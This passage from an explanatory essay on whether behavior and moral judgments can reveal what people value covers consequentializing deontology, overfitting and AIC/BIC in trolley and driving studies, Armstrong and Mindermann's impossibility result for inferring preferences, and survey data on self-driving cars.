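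Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion about agents with several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can represent such an agent's preferences only if the agent adds the objectives up with fixed weights. Apart from degenerate cases, it therefore can't represent "first avoid killing, then minimize deaths" or "keep the risk of killing below a certain level, then minimize deaths".

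That theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate find that for any policy that prescribes a single act in each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. So an absolutist's behavior can fit a reward function perfectly even when no reward function captures how the absolutist would rank the alternatives. A record of behavior contains much more information about what someone did than about how they would rank the alternatives. Skalse and Abate warn that, for this reason, reward-learning methods will often rest on a wrong model.

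Using several reward functions at once removes some of these limits. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterize every non-degenerate set of policies of this kind. But a modeler who needs several rewards has given up the single measure of good that made the original model look like simple consequentialism.

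### Same verdicts, different reasons

Suppose the modeler asks Maya about larger numbers, and she says she would push the man to save seven people. That rules out the absolute constraint, but it doesn't show that she is minimizing a total cost, because she could be a moderate deontologist. If her constraint against killing as a means gives way at the same number of lives that outweighs the penalty, the two theories imply the same choice for every number of people on the track.

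Dietrich and List separate a theory's verdicts from its reasons. They represent the reasons by which properties matter in a given choice and which sets of properties outweigh others. Different reasons can produce the same verdicts, so knowing every verdict may not reveal the theory. They compare this to a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about science, that two theories can predict all the same observations but explain them differently.

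Dietrich and List illustrate their approach with a case from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten people, but offers to spare nine if a visitor called Jim kills one. The number of deaths in each outcome is the same whoever is choosing. But whether an outcome involves a killing *by the chooser* depends on who is choosing. The captain's killing of ten has this property when the captain is choosing, but not when Jim is. They call a theory consequentialist only if all the properties that matter to it are, like the number of deaths, the same whoever is choosing. By that test, Maya's personal penalty is not consequentialist, even though it's a number that the modeler adds to a total.

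Dreier thinks very little is at stake in choosing between two theories that necessarily agree about which acts are right, because they differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone deciding what to do on the footbridge gets the same answer from both. Seth Lazar, a deontologist, consequentializes his own theory for purely practical reasons. The encyclopedia quotes his explanation that this lets him use decision theory to work out what the theory requires when information is imperfect.

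Portmore disagrees with Dreier because he thinks a moral theory should specify what makes acts right. Maya might refuse to push the man because he isn't hers to use, or because she wants to keep her own hands clean. Christopher Howard objects that consequentialized theories have to appeal to the second reason, which is rather self-indulgent. According to the encyclopedia, consequentialists can reply that respect for the man could itself explain why Maya ought to prefer not to push him.

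Reasons can also affect guidance when someone's other beliefs change. The encyclopedia compares an ordinary utilitarian with someone who maximizes pleasure because God wills it. They give the same advice as long as the believer thinks God wants the most pleasure. A believer who became convinced that God wanted people to torture children would have to conclude that torture was right, but the utilitarian wouldn't.

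Dreier is right that someone with a complete and correct list of verdicts would not need reasons in order to act. But a modeler with only a sample of choices doesn't have that list. Suppose Maya refuses to push someone in front of a trolley to save six people, but pushes to save seven. Her answers fit a model that counts the death of the person pushed plus a personal penalty of 5.2 deaths. A penalty of 5.8 fits equally well, and the two penalties lead to the same choice whenever the number of people who would die is certain. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the trolley will stop by itself and a 50% chance that it will kill 13 people. Refraining leads to 6.5 expected deaths. Pushing counts as 6.2 deaths with the smaller penalty and 6.8 with the larger one, so Maya should push only if the smaller penalty is right. Her earlier answers don't show which penalty is right, and she might reject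 both calculations. If she refuses because she thinks nobody may use a person's body on a gamble, asking her why would reveal more than estimating the penalty more precisely.

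## Should noisy data push us toward a simpler ethical theory?

If people's moral judgments are noisy, we have good reason to distrust a theory that adds an exception for every judgment it would otherwise get wrong. Some people go further and argue that noise should push us toward a very simple theory, perhaps even utilitarianism. Their argument comes from statistics, where simpler models often predict better. Whether noise should push us that far depends mostly on what we assumed before looking at the judgments.

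### Why simpler models can predict better

Suppose a researcher writes ten stories about broken promises and asks ten people about each one whether breaking the promise was wrong. For each story, 70% of the whole population would say yes. With only ten answers per story, the recorded shares will vary by chance, so one story might get 50% and another 90%. A model with a separate number for each story reproduces these shares exactly. It overfits, which means it matches the noise in the data, and its predictions for the whole population will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. A model with a single number for all ten stories averages a hundred answers, and its predictions will typically be off by about 5 points.

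The single number can predict better even when the stories differ. Suppose the true shares typically differ from the average by about 10 points. The single number is then off by about 11 points, which is still better than 14 points for the separate numbers. But if the researcher asks 100 people about each story, the separate numbers are off by only 4 or 5 points, and the more complex model predicts better. So the best level of complexity depends on the amount of data as well as the noise.

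The most direct check for overfitting is held-out prediction, which the driving studies used. Modelers also use formulas that penalize complexity. Two common ones are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the highest probability the model can give to the recorded data. Lower scores are better. A closer fit reduces −2 ln L, but each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and ln n to BIC. BIC's penalty is larger when n is at least 8.

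AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same source, whereas BIC approximates how probable each model is relative to the others, given the data and assuming they were all equally probable beforehand.

### Does the best model value people equally?

The choice of formula matters in the virtual-driving experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues. Their 20-parameter obstacle model ranks a boy above a man and a man above a woman, while their 7-parameter cluster model assigns the same value to every single human. For the slow trials, n is 909, so ln n is about 6.81.

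The researchers reported BIC but not AIC. The AIC figures below are new calculations, made by subtracting BIC's penalty from the reported scores to get −2 ln L and then adding AIC's penalty.

| | Separate values (20 parameters) | Equal values for single humans (7 parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 ln L | 420.6 | 449.5 |
| BIC penalty | 136.2 | 47.7 |
| **BIC** | **556.8** | **497.2** |
| AIC penalty | 40 | 14 |
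| **AIC** | **460.6** | **463.5** |

The 13 extra parameters improve the fit by 28.9, which is slightly more than the AIC penalty of 26 but much less than the BIC penalty of 88.6. A modeler will therefore choose the model that ranks a boy, a man and a woman under AIC, and the one that values them equally under BIC. The calculation assumes that the researchers used n = 909 in their BIC, but the AIC ranking would be the same for any n above about 727.

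The difference in AIC is small, and the models predict held-out choices almost equally well. The extra parameters distinguish between animals and between objects as well as between people, so the lower AIC doesn't show that ranking people improved the fit. Testing that would require fitting a model with separate values only for people. The researchers also chose the simpler model's categories by comparing BICs on the same choices, so a count of seven parameters understates how far they adapted it to the data.

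Noise can change which model scores better. In the fast trials, where participants made many more mistakes, the same calculation gives an AIC of 675 for the 20-parameter model and 658 for the 7-parameter one, so the simpler model now scores better under both formulas. The noisier data may just be too poor to reveal the distinctions people make, so it would be rash to conclude that they value one another more equally when they are in a hurry.

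### Millions of decisions

With enough data, the penalty for complexity hardly matters. In the Moral Machine study by Agrawal and colleagues, the neural network did worse than the 22-parameter "Hybrid" model on small samples, but on the largest it had the better AIC (0.999 per decision, compared with 1.052). The network's 3,000 or so extra parameters add about 6,000 points to its AIC, but over 15.2 million decisions that is only 0.0004 per decision, far less than its advantage of 0.053. BIC's penalty would still be only about 0.003 per decision. Agrawal and colleagues warn that with this much data, such formulas will favor a more complex model even if it improves each prediction only trivially.

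If the best-scoring model were automatically the best ethical theory, that theory would be a network that nobody could state or consciously follow. In this case, more data led to more rules. The researchers' readable model matched the network's AIC only after they used the network to find rules their model was missing.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* applies the same procedure to a task in which people compare options with several attributes. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur, a large model of human behavior, predicted correctly and a simpler model didn't. They used these choices to build a model that predicted as well as Centaur but remained interpretable. A complex model can therefore help researchers find a simpler one, but they still need data to determine which simplifications work.

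*Biting Bullets*, an essay on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's book about overfitting in philosophy, considers the objection that modern AI models have enormous numbers of parameters and don't seem to overfit. Williamson replies, roughly, that philosophers usually want understanding, which they can't get from a black box. That's a sensible reason to want a simple theory, but it's different from the statistical one, because being easier to understand doesn't make a theory more likely to be correct.

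### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson's *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002) treats ethics as a kind of curve fitting. The data are moral intuitions about particular cases, and the curves are sets of principles, each paired with an account of how intuitions go wrong. Hanson compares candidates by multiplying each one's prior, which is how probable it seemed before considering the intuitions, by the probability of those intuitions if the candidate is correct. Priors usually favor simpler principles. The larger the errors we expect in the intuitions, the more we should prefer the simpler of two candidates.

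Suppose one theory requires always saving the most lives, and another adds a constraint against pushing people to their deaths. Someone initially thinks the simpler theory is 20 times as probable as the other. They then judge ten cases. The simpler theory matches eight of their judgments, and the theory with the constraint matches all ten.

Suppose each judgment independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each mismatch then counts against the simpler theory by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, and the two together count by 361 to 1. That outweighs the prior in favor of the simpler theory, so the theory with the constraint ends up about 18 times as probable. If each judgment instead has a 30% chance of being wrong, each mismatch counts by only 7 to 3, and the two together by about 5.4 to 1, so the simpler theory remains nearly 4 times as probable.

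Hanson questions the intuition that health care deserves special moral treatment. He treats an arbitrary historical origin and a hidden bias toward oneself or one's group as signs that an intuition is in error. On his account, our ancestors cared for sick allies partly to demonstrate loyalty, but people today still believe they provide care purely for the patient's benefit. He recommends finding principles that fit our intuitions about other matters and applying them to health care. He thinks distrusting a broad enough set of intuitions "might, but need not" lead us to something as simple as utilitarianism.

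The same reasoning applies to behavior. If people's actions are a noisy guide to what they want, a modeler who expects more noise should infer simpler preferences, but also needs an account of the mistakes people make. Utilitarianism can seem the natural conclusion, because its single principle of giving people what they want applies to almost every choice, unlike a rule against killing, which rarely applies.

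But noise helps the simpler theory only by making the evidence against it count for less. If each judgment in the example had a 50% chance of being wrong, the judgments would carry no information, and the simpler theory would keep the 20 to 1 lead it started with, regardless of how well it fit them. Someone who started out 20 times as confident in "never kill" would keep that theory instead. Hanson accepts that people who expect large, highly correlated errors will end up with whatever their priors strongly favor, which could be moral skepticism.

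### Systematic errors

If errors are independent, more judgments can overcome them. Suppose the person in the example considers ten variations on pushing someone to their death and judges every one wrong. Even with a 30% chance of error each time, the ten judgments together favor the constraint by about 4,800 to 1, which outweighs a prior of 20 to 1.

A defender of the simpler theory can reply that these errors are probably not independent. If all ten judgments come from the same squeamishness about physical contact, they provide little more evidence than one. This is a good reply, and it applies to much of moral philosophy, where people often attack a theory with many versions of the same counterexample. It can be reasonable to keep a theory that gets one kind of case wrong if it does well on most other kinds.

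A preference for simplicity doesn't correct systematic errors. If a bathroom scale reads five kilograms too high, the simplest curve through its readings will be five kilograms too high. Many people in slave-owning societies sincerely judged slavery to be permissible. A simple theory fitted to their judgments could permit it too, and surveying more of these people would only have made the theory look better supported.

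Hanson's method for health care avoids some of this problem because he identifies suspect intuitions and gives them less weight. His argument then depends on his evolutionary account of where those intuitions came from. If that account is wrong, a preference for simplicity doesn't give him a reason to distrust those intuitions in particular.

### Overfitting in moral philosophy

In *Moral Overfitting* (2025), the philosopher Audrey Powers argues that philosophers risk overfitting when they revise their principles to accommodate more and more cases. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which have no exceptions and help determine what is right, from moral models, which predict a moral verdict from the facts of a case. A model can be useful even if it's simplified or sometimes wrong, as models in biology often are.

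Powers's main example is Kant, who held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. This principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. One could make the principle fit that view by adding an exception for marriage, though Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. The exception would match what people around Kant took for granted, but it would also predict that unequal pay and inequality in public life are acceptable. Accommodating the prejudice would also remove a reason to question it.

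In this example, a simple principle exposes a systematic error because people have reasons independent of their views about marriage to accept the principle. "Inferiors should obey their natural superiors" is also a simple principle, but it would fit the prejudice perfectly.

Powers is particularly worried about the trolley literature, in which philosophers keep inventing cases and adjusting their principles to fit. The index of one book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem". In another of her cases, a trolley and a tractor are both heading toward five people, and turning the trolley would kill one person whose body would stop the tractor. If philosophers revise a principle to fit the tractor case, it may do worse on ordinary choices.

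The usual statistical safeguards are hard to apply here. Powers doubts that ethics has enough good data to hold some back for testing, and it isn't clear how to choose which. Nobody can check a verdict about the trolley problem the way a forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky. Predicting people's judgments about new cases wouldn't show that a theory is right, because those judgments might be wrong. Powers would use simplicity only to choose between models that are equally good in every other relevant respect.

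Powers instead suggests that the cases that can force a revision should come from a simple recipe and call for the same kind of moral evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates both the original trolley case and the footbridge case, but the tractor case needs an extra clause. Powers doesn't treat this as a strict test, because a strange case could matter for other reasons.

These safeguards help utilitarians less than they might hope. They make it easier to ignore the exotic cases behind some very complicated theories of constraints. But the footbridge case easily passes Powers's test, and what most people say about it conflicts with the life-counting rule.

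### What counts as simple?

A preference for simplicity doesn't automatically favor consequentialism. "Never lie" is about as simple as a moral rule can be. *Biting Bullets* points out that principled Kantians, like utilitarians, accept some very odd verdicts to keep their theories simple. A Kantian who rejects all deception may have to object to surprise parties. In the Moral Machine study, a large enough penalty on the number of fitted parameters would have favored the "Deontological" model, which had 2, over the "Utilitarian" one.

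How simple a theory looks also depends on the vocabulary available for stating it. "Never use anyone merely as a means" is short if the language already has a term for using someone merely as a means, but spelling out what that involves could take pages. "Maximize total well-being" has the same problem, because a full statement would have to define well-being and include a way to compare it between people.

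*The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice* (2024) argues that objective measures of simplicity are hard to find, and that we have no way to decide whether to prioritize ontological simplicity (fewer kinds of things) or ideological simplicity (fewer basic concepts). A utilitarian theory with only one basic value could score well on ideological simplicity, but that wouldn't show why ideological simplicity matters most.

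A modeler can reduce the problem by fixing one vocabulary in advance and using it for every theory. This stops anyone from inventing a convenient term after seeing the data. The result will still depend on the vocabulary, so the modeler should check whether another reasonable choice would change which theory is selected.

### What if morality is complicated?

In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross argues that it matters more for an ethical theory to fit the facts than to be simple. He considers two theories that he calls "each in its way simple": Kant's view that duties such as keeping promises never give way to duties such as relieving distress, and G. E. Moore's view that our only duty is to produce good. Ross thinks his own account of several competing duties fits the facts better than either.

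Ross's objection is strong against anyone who assumes that the correct theory must be short. Physicists have often succeeded by looking for simple laws, but that doesn't show that morality has one. Hanson could answer that Ross is too confident in the moral convictions he treats as data. If many of them are mistaken, a theory that fits them closely will repeat the mistakes.

A more modest defense of simple theories is that they are useful approximations, even though morality may be complicated. With ten answers per story, the single number for broken promises predicted better than ten separate numbers, even when the stories really differed. Similarly, someone with a few unreliable moral judgments might do better to follow a simple rule than to build a theory around all of them. But that would not be a reason to think the rule was the whole of morality, just as the better predictions gave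 the researcher no reason to think all ten stories were alike.

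## Can behavior reveal what people value if people make mistakes?

Behavior can reveal what people value, but only if we also assume something about how they make mistakes. Suppose Tom thinks he should give to charity but walks past a collection box without giving. He may not care about the charity as much as he thinks. He may care about it but be too weak-willed to give. Or he may not have noticed the box.

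All three explanations fit what Tom did. Suppose he would lose 5 units of value today by giving, and any benefit to him would come tomorrow.

| Explanation | Value of the benefit | How Tom decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't care | 0 | Weighs everything correctly | 0 is less than 5, so he walks past |
| He is weak-willed | 8 | Halves the value of anything a day away | 4 is less than 5, so he walks past |
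| He didn't notice | 8 | Weighs everything correctly, but thinks there is no box | He walks past |

If Tom is weak-willed, he might discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. A week earlier, the benefit looks worth 8/9 (0.89) and the cost 5/8 (0.63), so he sincerely plans to give, but on the day the cost looks larger.

A modeler who uses the softmax rule allows only for random mistakes. If Tom walks past the box every day for a year, the modeler will conclude that he would rather keep the money, and will grow more confident with more data. An experimenter could learn more by putting a bright sign on the box. If Tom then starts giving, he probably hadn't noticed the box before. But he might be giving because he dislikes being seen ignoring a sign, so even this test depends on an assumption about how he decides.

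### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns the reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and weaknesses. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

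p(R) = π.

An observer who knows only π has to work out both p and R. This is like having to identify two numbers when you know only that their product is 12.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof simply uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Tom's behavior is therefore compatible with his valuing charity above everything else, not caring about it, or wanting it to fail.

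This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one about the driver who avoided the street past the school. That driver was at least roughly rational, so an observer could open a new back road to test whether the driver disliked endangering children or loved highways. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Tom would do in every situation, including with a sign on the box, so the observer would learn nothing from another experiment.

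Tom could lose a lot if an assistant tries to serve his values without assuming anything about his planner. The assistant's regret is the value lost by not doing what would be best for him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Tom's behavior gives it at least half the worst possible regret. If the worst possible regret is 100, every course of action risks a regret of at least 50.

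### Three explanations that are too easy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behavior perfectly. They call these pairs degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does whatever Tom does, regardless of reward | Zero for everything |
| Always picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Tom does, 0 for anything else |
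| Always picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Tom does, 0 for anything else |

These pairs all predict that Tom will walk past the box, but they differ in what they imply for an assistant trying to help him. If the first pair is right, nothing matters to Tom. If the second is right, he is doing exactly what he wants, and the assistant should help him keep walking. If the third is right, he gets everything wrong, and the assistant should make him do something else, whatever he is doing.

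The degenerate pairs are contrived, but they are simple by a standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Preferring explanations that are simple by this measure therefore doesn't rule them out.

Suppose the shortest program for Tom's whole policy is a million bits long, and it takes 50 bits of code to run a planner on a reward function. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy must then take at least 999,950 bits, because otherwise the pair plus those 50 bits would be a shorter program for the policy. A programmer can build a degenerate pair by adding an instruction such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does" to the million-bit program. If the addition takes 100 bits, the degenerate pair takes 1,000,100 bits, which is at most 150 more than the simplest pair that fits.

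Favoring the simplest explanation also does little to distinguish Tom's values from their exact opposite. Suppose he values charity but is weak-willed. A modeler can reverse every reward, so that Tom hates charity, and have the planner reverse them again before using them. The new pair of rewards and planner predicts the same behavior and is only slightly longer to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other ways to measure complexity. Penalizing programs that run slowly doesn't exclude the planner that ignores reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

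### How strong is the case against simplicity?

Even if the degenerate explanations are simple, the realistic one may be simpler. The shortest program for Tom's behavior may run his actual planner on his actual values. The realistic pair could then be the simplest explanation, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they have to contain that program. Even a slight difference could matter, because in a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. An explanation with 20 extra bits is about a million times less probable.

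Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic pair is considerably more complex, and they call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of this effect for every product. But the policy already contains all this detail, because it includes what each person would pay, so the argument doesn't show that the realistic pair is more complex than the policy.

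A better argument is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both between cultures and within them, and the same person can change their mind after hearing an argument. Choosing one division of Tom's behavior into values and mistakes therefore seems to require information that his behavior doesn't contain. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, because the shortest program might happen to divide his behavior correctly.

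The results also depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the realistic explanation and every alternative takes thousands of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the steps that build their alternative pairs add no more than c bits, but they leave the choice of how small c should be to intuition. A peer reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) objected to this kind of constant in a draft because, if it is large, an enormous number of explanations count as nearly the simplest, and being one of them means little. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

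The theorem that any values fit any behavior doesn't depend on these claims about complexity. Someone who hopes simplicity will identify Tom's real values would still need a reason to think it does.

### What is a normative assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's planner or reward function that nobody can deduce from observations alone. One example in Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) is that people are at least weakly rational, and another is that they often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen.

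The word "normative" can be misleading here, because calling Tom's impatience a mistake means that it keeps him from getting what he values, not that he morally ought to give. A burglar who forgets to turn off the alarm also makes a mistake, and correcting for it shows only that the burglar wanted the jewelry. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is", but their "ought" is just the person's reward function. Their normative assumptions are therefore not bridge premises, and someone who infers Tom's values correctly still needs a bridge premise to conclude anything about what he ought to do.

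Looking inside the planner does not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She might call because she wants to win money and believes from the cards that her hand is better, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and believes from his confident manner that his hand is better. These two reward functions are opposites in this situation.

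If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But this works only if the variable labeled "chance of winning" represents that estimate, and a brain has no labeled variables.

### Modeling known mistakes

Modelers can instead specify the mistakes they expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who choose by the softmax rule but may also have false beliefs or discount hyperbolically. It uses Bayes's rule to infer preferences, beliefs and biases together.

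In one example, someone takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut store just before reaching it. Another branch of the same store was closer to where they started, so a simple preference for donuts doesn't explain the route. If they knew about both branches, the two main explanations under the model are that they choose very erratically or that they gave in to a temptation they hadn't foreseen. If they were tempted, they must value the cafe more than the donuts, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

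In another example, the person eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once, taking a long detour around the donut store. The model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 participants, 27 of them (54%) also thought the person preferred the cafe, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Still, anyone who only counted visits would have concluded that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than other people's guesses.

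Assuming that people make the wrong kind of mistake can lead to worse inferences about their values than assuming they make none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a modeler who allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

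When the modeler does know the bias, it can make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the move doesn't show which reward they want more. An overoptimistic person risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar advantage in uncertainty. A doctor who isn't sure which patients are ill has to weigh needless treatment against missed illness, and an observer can learn from that tradeoff, which would never arise if the doctor always knew who was ill.

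### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues used a neural network to try to learn the planner, meaning how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions, instead of specifying it. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrators moving around small grids with rewards in some squares. Some kinds were shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half also made random mistakes.

The researchers tried two assumptions to get around the impossibility result. The first was that the rewards in some tasks were known. They used these rewards to train the planner, then inferred the rewards in other tasks. The second was that demonstrators were close to rational, so they trained the planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent and then adjusted it to fit the observed behavior.

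They scored each method by the share of the available reward an ideal agent would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. On average, the version with known rewards scored 89.5% and the version with a rational starting point scored 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when trained to assume softmax choices and 67.0% when trained to assume perfect rationality. Learning the planner and rewards together, without known rewards or a rational starting point, scored 2.6%.

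The researchers also tested how well the inferred planner and rewards predicted actions after they moved the walls. The results for a perfectly rational demonstrator show how far apart prediction and understanding can be:

| Method | Share of available reward | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, no rational starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Learned planner, rational starting point | 88.5% | 63.6% |
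| Exact rational planner, specified in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted behavior best learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, while the method that predicted worst learned the most. Accuracy is a harsh test because several actions are often equally good, and a method is marked wrong if it predicts one the demonstrator didn't take. But a modeler who chose between these methods by accuracy alone would have picked the one that failed to find the rewards.

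The exact planner assumed perfect rationality, but it also scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for demonstrators who had a bias, such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and made no random mistakes. Its score fell to 8.7% when an otherwise rational demonstrator chose by the softmax rule, which produces random mistakes.

Applying this approach to people would require tasks in which we already know what they want. A chess player in a tournament, for example, presumably wants to win. But Shah and colleagues also assume that people make the same mistakes in similar tasks, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Studying how Tom plays chess might reveal very little about whether he is weak-willed about charity.

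*More Than Irrational* (2025) keeps the planner's general form fixed and learns one number within it, the agent's memory limit. The simulated agents act optimally on beliefs distorted by fading memory, and the method recovers an agent's limit from fewer than 100 steps. Such a method can be efficient when the modeler knows what kind of limit to look for.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Suppose Tom moves to a new town and tries its charities to see which he most likes supporting. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone like Tom after seeing his choices but not how rewarding he finds them.

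The first case is a no-regret learner, Tom, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. An observer can do almost as well as Tom by guessing that his latest choice is the best one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and Tom's total loss over T choices is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T).

But the observer may learn only which option is best. Suppose Tom gives only to the food bank from the first day. He may like the food bank best, or he may like all the charities equally. He has no regret in either case, so his choices will never show which is true. Any method of guessing his full reward function will, in at least one of these cases, have a total error that grows in proportion to the number of choices.

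The observer can learn more if Tom chooses by the softmax rule and his estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Tom will then sometimes choose options he likes less, but how often he chooses each option shows how much he likes it. To estimate how much Tom values each option, the observer takes the natural logarithm of its frequency and subtracts the average of the logarithms for all the options. If Tom gives to the food bank 60% of the time, the animal shelter 30% and the museum 10%, their estimated values are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

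Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method works in the long run if Tom learns quickly enough. For example, if his total error over T choices grows like √T, the observer's grows at most like √(T log T), so the observer's average error per choice shrinks toward zero. The guarantee applies only once Tom has tried every option, and it is weak if he chooses some of them very rarely.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
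|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The softmax choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The full reward function | Impossible in general | Possible |

The conjectures concern particular limits on the error. When Tom faces the same options each time, the result about the full reward function already implies a weaker guarantee about the best option. If every estimated reward is off by at most 0.1, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best option.

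These results still depend on normative assumptions. The softmax method requires the observer to know how sensitive Tom's choices are to reward. If he is twice as sensitive as the observer thinks, the true differences between the charities are half as large as estimated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfect softmax chooser would have to estimate every reward exactly, which real people can't do.

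The guarantees also require Tom's mistakes to fade. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies a lasting bias that makes people underreact to bad outcomes and cling to their initial expectations. It shows that watching such a person can fail no matter how long it continues, but that an AI system can identify such biases by intervening. For example, the system might give Tom evidence that his favorite charity wastes money and see how he responds. But his response is still part of his policy, so interpreting it requires an assumption about the form of the bias.

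### Words and common sense

We could ask Tom why he didn't give, and most people would believe him if he said he hadn't seen the box. Armstrong replies that speech is behavior too, so an observer needs a theory of when people say what they mean. For example, a dishonest politician's speech is poor evidence of what the politician wants. The impossibility result still applies if we add everything people have ever said or written to the observed behavior.

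In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples of preferences and biases would teach an AI system to interpret the rest. The system could then learn from psychology papers and novels as a human reader does. In his pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalize, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. For instance, paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number looks formally much like paying more because it tastes better.

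People understand one another's aims reasonably well, and Armstrong says the result is not a form of radical skepticism. He and Mindermann argue that people manage this because they share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city. He thinks nobody knows how to work out what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what that person would do in any situation. He calls the model of the person's mistakes "the main affair" because a perfect predictive model would only copy the person, mistakes included.

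Common sense is most reliable when people agree about what counts as a mistake. Nearly everyone would agree that Tom made one if he overlooked the box. People are much less likely to agree about Maya, who wouldn't push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. A utilitarian might think squeamishness keeps her from acting on her concern for the five, while a Kantian might think she is acting on her respect for the man. A modeler who treats her refusal as an error will find that she values saving the most lives, and one who treats it as a value will find a constraint on how lives may be saved. Neither result is independent evidence about which ethical theory she holds, because each modeler assumed the answer when deciding what counted as a mistake.

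## What if people say one thing and do another?

If people say one thing and do another, a theory fitted to their words can differ from one fitted to their actions. More data won't settle which theory to use. Choosing between them requires a reason to trust one kind of evidence over the other, and that reason is usually a view about what matters.

### Approving of a car and buying it

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

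The researchers then asked people to imagine riding in the car with someone else. Even when the other passenger was a family member, participants on average rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at any cost.

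The life-counting rule is a good fit for people's answers about what is moral but a poor fit for their answers about what they would buy. To predict the answers about buying, a modeler would have to give the passengers' lives much more weight than anyone else's.

A person can, without hypocrisy, want every car to minimize deaths but not want to own the only one that does. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimized deaths, but each person would be safer still in a car that didn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because a law that bound everyone would resolve the dilemma, yet average support for one stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. So participants either cared more about themselves and their families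 than their moral answers suggest, or disliked the government making this choice for them.

These surveys asked people about buying a car but did not observe any purchases, so the study compares two things people said. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that they measured opinion just as the public issue was emerging, and that the gap might not last.

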